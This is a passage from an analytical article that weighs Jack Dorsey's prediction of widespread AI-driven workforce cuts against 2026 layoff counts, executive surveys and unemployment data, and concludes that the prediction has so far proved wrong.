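Still, the announcements were no longer coming mainly from technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer product makers and insurers were tying AI "to long-term plans for how the work gets done". Dorsey's prediction was about companies in general, so this is better evidence for it than more cuts at software companies would be.

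Financial technology companies, the ones most like Block, also cut more jobs. In May they announced 5,731 cuts, and most of the announcements cited AI, according to Blumenfeld. By the end of November, the industry's total for the year was 15,034, more than triple the total a year earlier.

### What the count leaves out

The main weakness of these figures is that they record the reasons employers give. Nobody checks whether AI could do the work, so the totals include any AI-washing. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* mentions sceptics who doubt that AI is the only cause, and notes that some companies' shares have risen after they turned to AI.

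A month's total of AI-related layoffs can depend heavily on how one large employer's cuts are classified when it gives several reasons for them. Duarte includes the 16,000 jobs Amazon cut in January. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed only about 7,600 of all January's cuts to AI, so it cannot have counted Amazon's in full.

Some of the cuts attributed to AI may also have little to do with what AI can do. Commenting on April's figures, Andy Challenger said that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was taking the money for those roles. A company that dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centres is moving money from staff to equipment, whereas Dorsey described cutting jobs because a smaller team could do more. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts expected AI investment for the year at more than $730 billion,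 which gives companies a strong reason to look for savings.

The count can also be too low. It misses jobs that companies cut by not replacing people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas also lists restructuring as a separate reason, with 73,649 cuts by the end of August, and some of those companies may have been reorganising around AI without saying so. Announced cuts are not the same as jobs lost, and CME Group warns that Challenger's report does not separate immediate layoffs from later ones.

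Employers outside government announced 507,685 job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, 15% fewer than a year earlier. The total should have risen if many companies were copying Block on top of their usual layoffs. Companies may have had fewer other reasons to cut jobs, and some may also have blamed AI for cuts they would previously have explained differently.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market data company Lightcast advise companies planning job cuts because of AI to name the work that AI changes. Outsiders can use the same standard to judge companies' explanations. Procter & Gamble at least identified a department, whereas Atlassian's reference to the "AI era" could apply to any job in the company.

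### What executives plan to do

EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) reports a November 2026 poll by ResumeTemplates.com in which 56% of US managers expected their employers to cut staff in early 2027. Only 21% thought the cuts were definite, while the other 35% thought them probable. The timing fits Dorsey's deadline almost exactly, but the managers were predicting cuts of any size and for any reason. ResumeTemplates.com, a website for job seekers, also benefits when people worry about losing their jobs.

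Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives is a better guide to companies' plans. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7% over three years. If half of all companies had been planning to cut 40% of their staff, and companies were of similar size, the average would have been around 20%. The survey ended just before Block's announcement, so some executives may have changed their plans since.

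Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, told a Fortune conference in October that she expected more companies to put AI agents on their organisation charts beside human teams, with workers training and directing them. She said she had "already heard about a couple companies doing this" and that "we're on the frontier".

Companies can change a lot without putting software on their organisation charts, which are only one part of what Dorsey was predicting. It is difficult, though, to be on the frontier of a change that most companies are about to finish. Dorsey wrote in February that Block was not early and that most companies were late, but Ahuja's description eight months later makes it sound as though Block was early.

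### Is the prediction still possible?

Cuts of around 40% have clearly not been widespread. The United States has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs. If companies with half of those jobs had cut 40% of their staff, about 27 million jobs would have gone. Instead, new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 in a week around the start of December, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

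The prediction also fails if a 10% cut is enough to count. Employers attributed about 130,000 job cuts to AI between March and November. About 20,000 American companies have at least 500 employees, and a 10% cut at the smallest of them would be 50 jobs. The 130,000 cuts could therefore cover at most 2,600 of these companies, or 13%. The real share must be far lower, because many of the cuts came from employers with tens of thousands of staff.

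This calculation misses cuts that companies never announced, but reaching half of those companies would take at least 500,000 job cuts, nearly four times as many as the firm counted. The remaining time can't change the answer either, because three more months as high as May's record would raise the maximum to only about 25%.

Whether most companies have reorganised around AI is harder to measure, because nobody counts reorganisations. Just over 21% of American businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, so most businesses, counting those of every size, cannot have reorganised around it. Surveys that give more weight to large employers find much higher use, and most of those employers may well have changed some teams or jobs because of AI. A company could claim to have done that after giving its staff a chatbot and merging two departments. But counting such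 small changes would make Dorsey's prediction nearly meaningless, because he was predicting something much more specific.

Dorsey was right that more companies would connect AI to the number of people they employ, and that this would spread beyond technology. He was wrong mainly in expecting it to happen so soon. Procter & Gamble may have reached a similar conclusion, but it gave itself until 2030 to act on it. Companies that wait can learn from the mistakes of companies like Block. Dorsey warned that late companies would be forced to change, but that happens only after a competitor becomes noticeably cheaper or better, which usually takes more than a year.

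Adams reported Dorsey's claim in August that other businesses could copy Block's reorganisation. This is weaker than his February prediction because it has no deadline and concerns what companies could do, not what most of them will do. Dorsey did not withdraw the prediction when he made the later claim, which could still prove correct even though the prediction was wrong.
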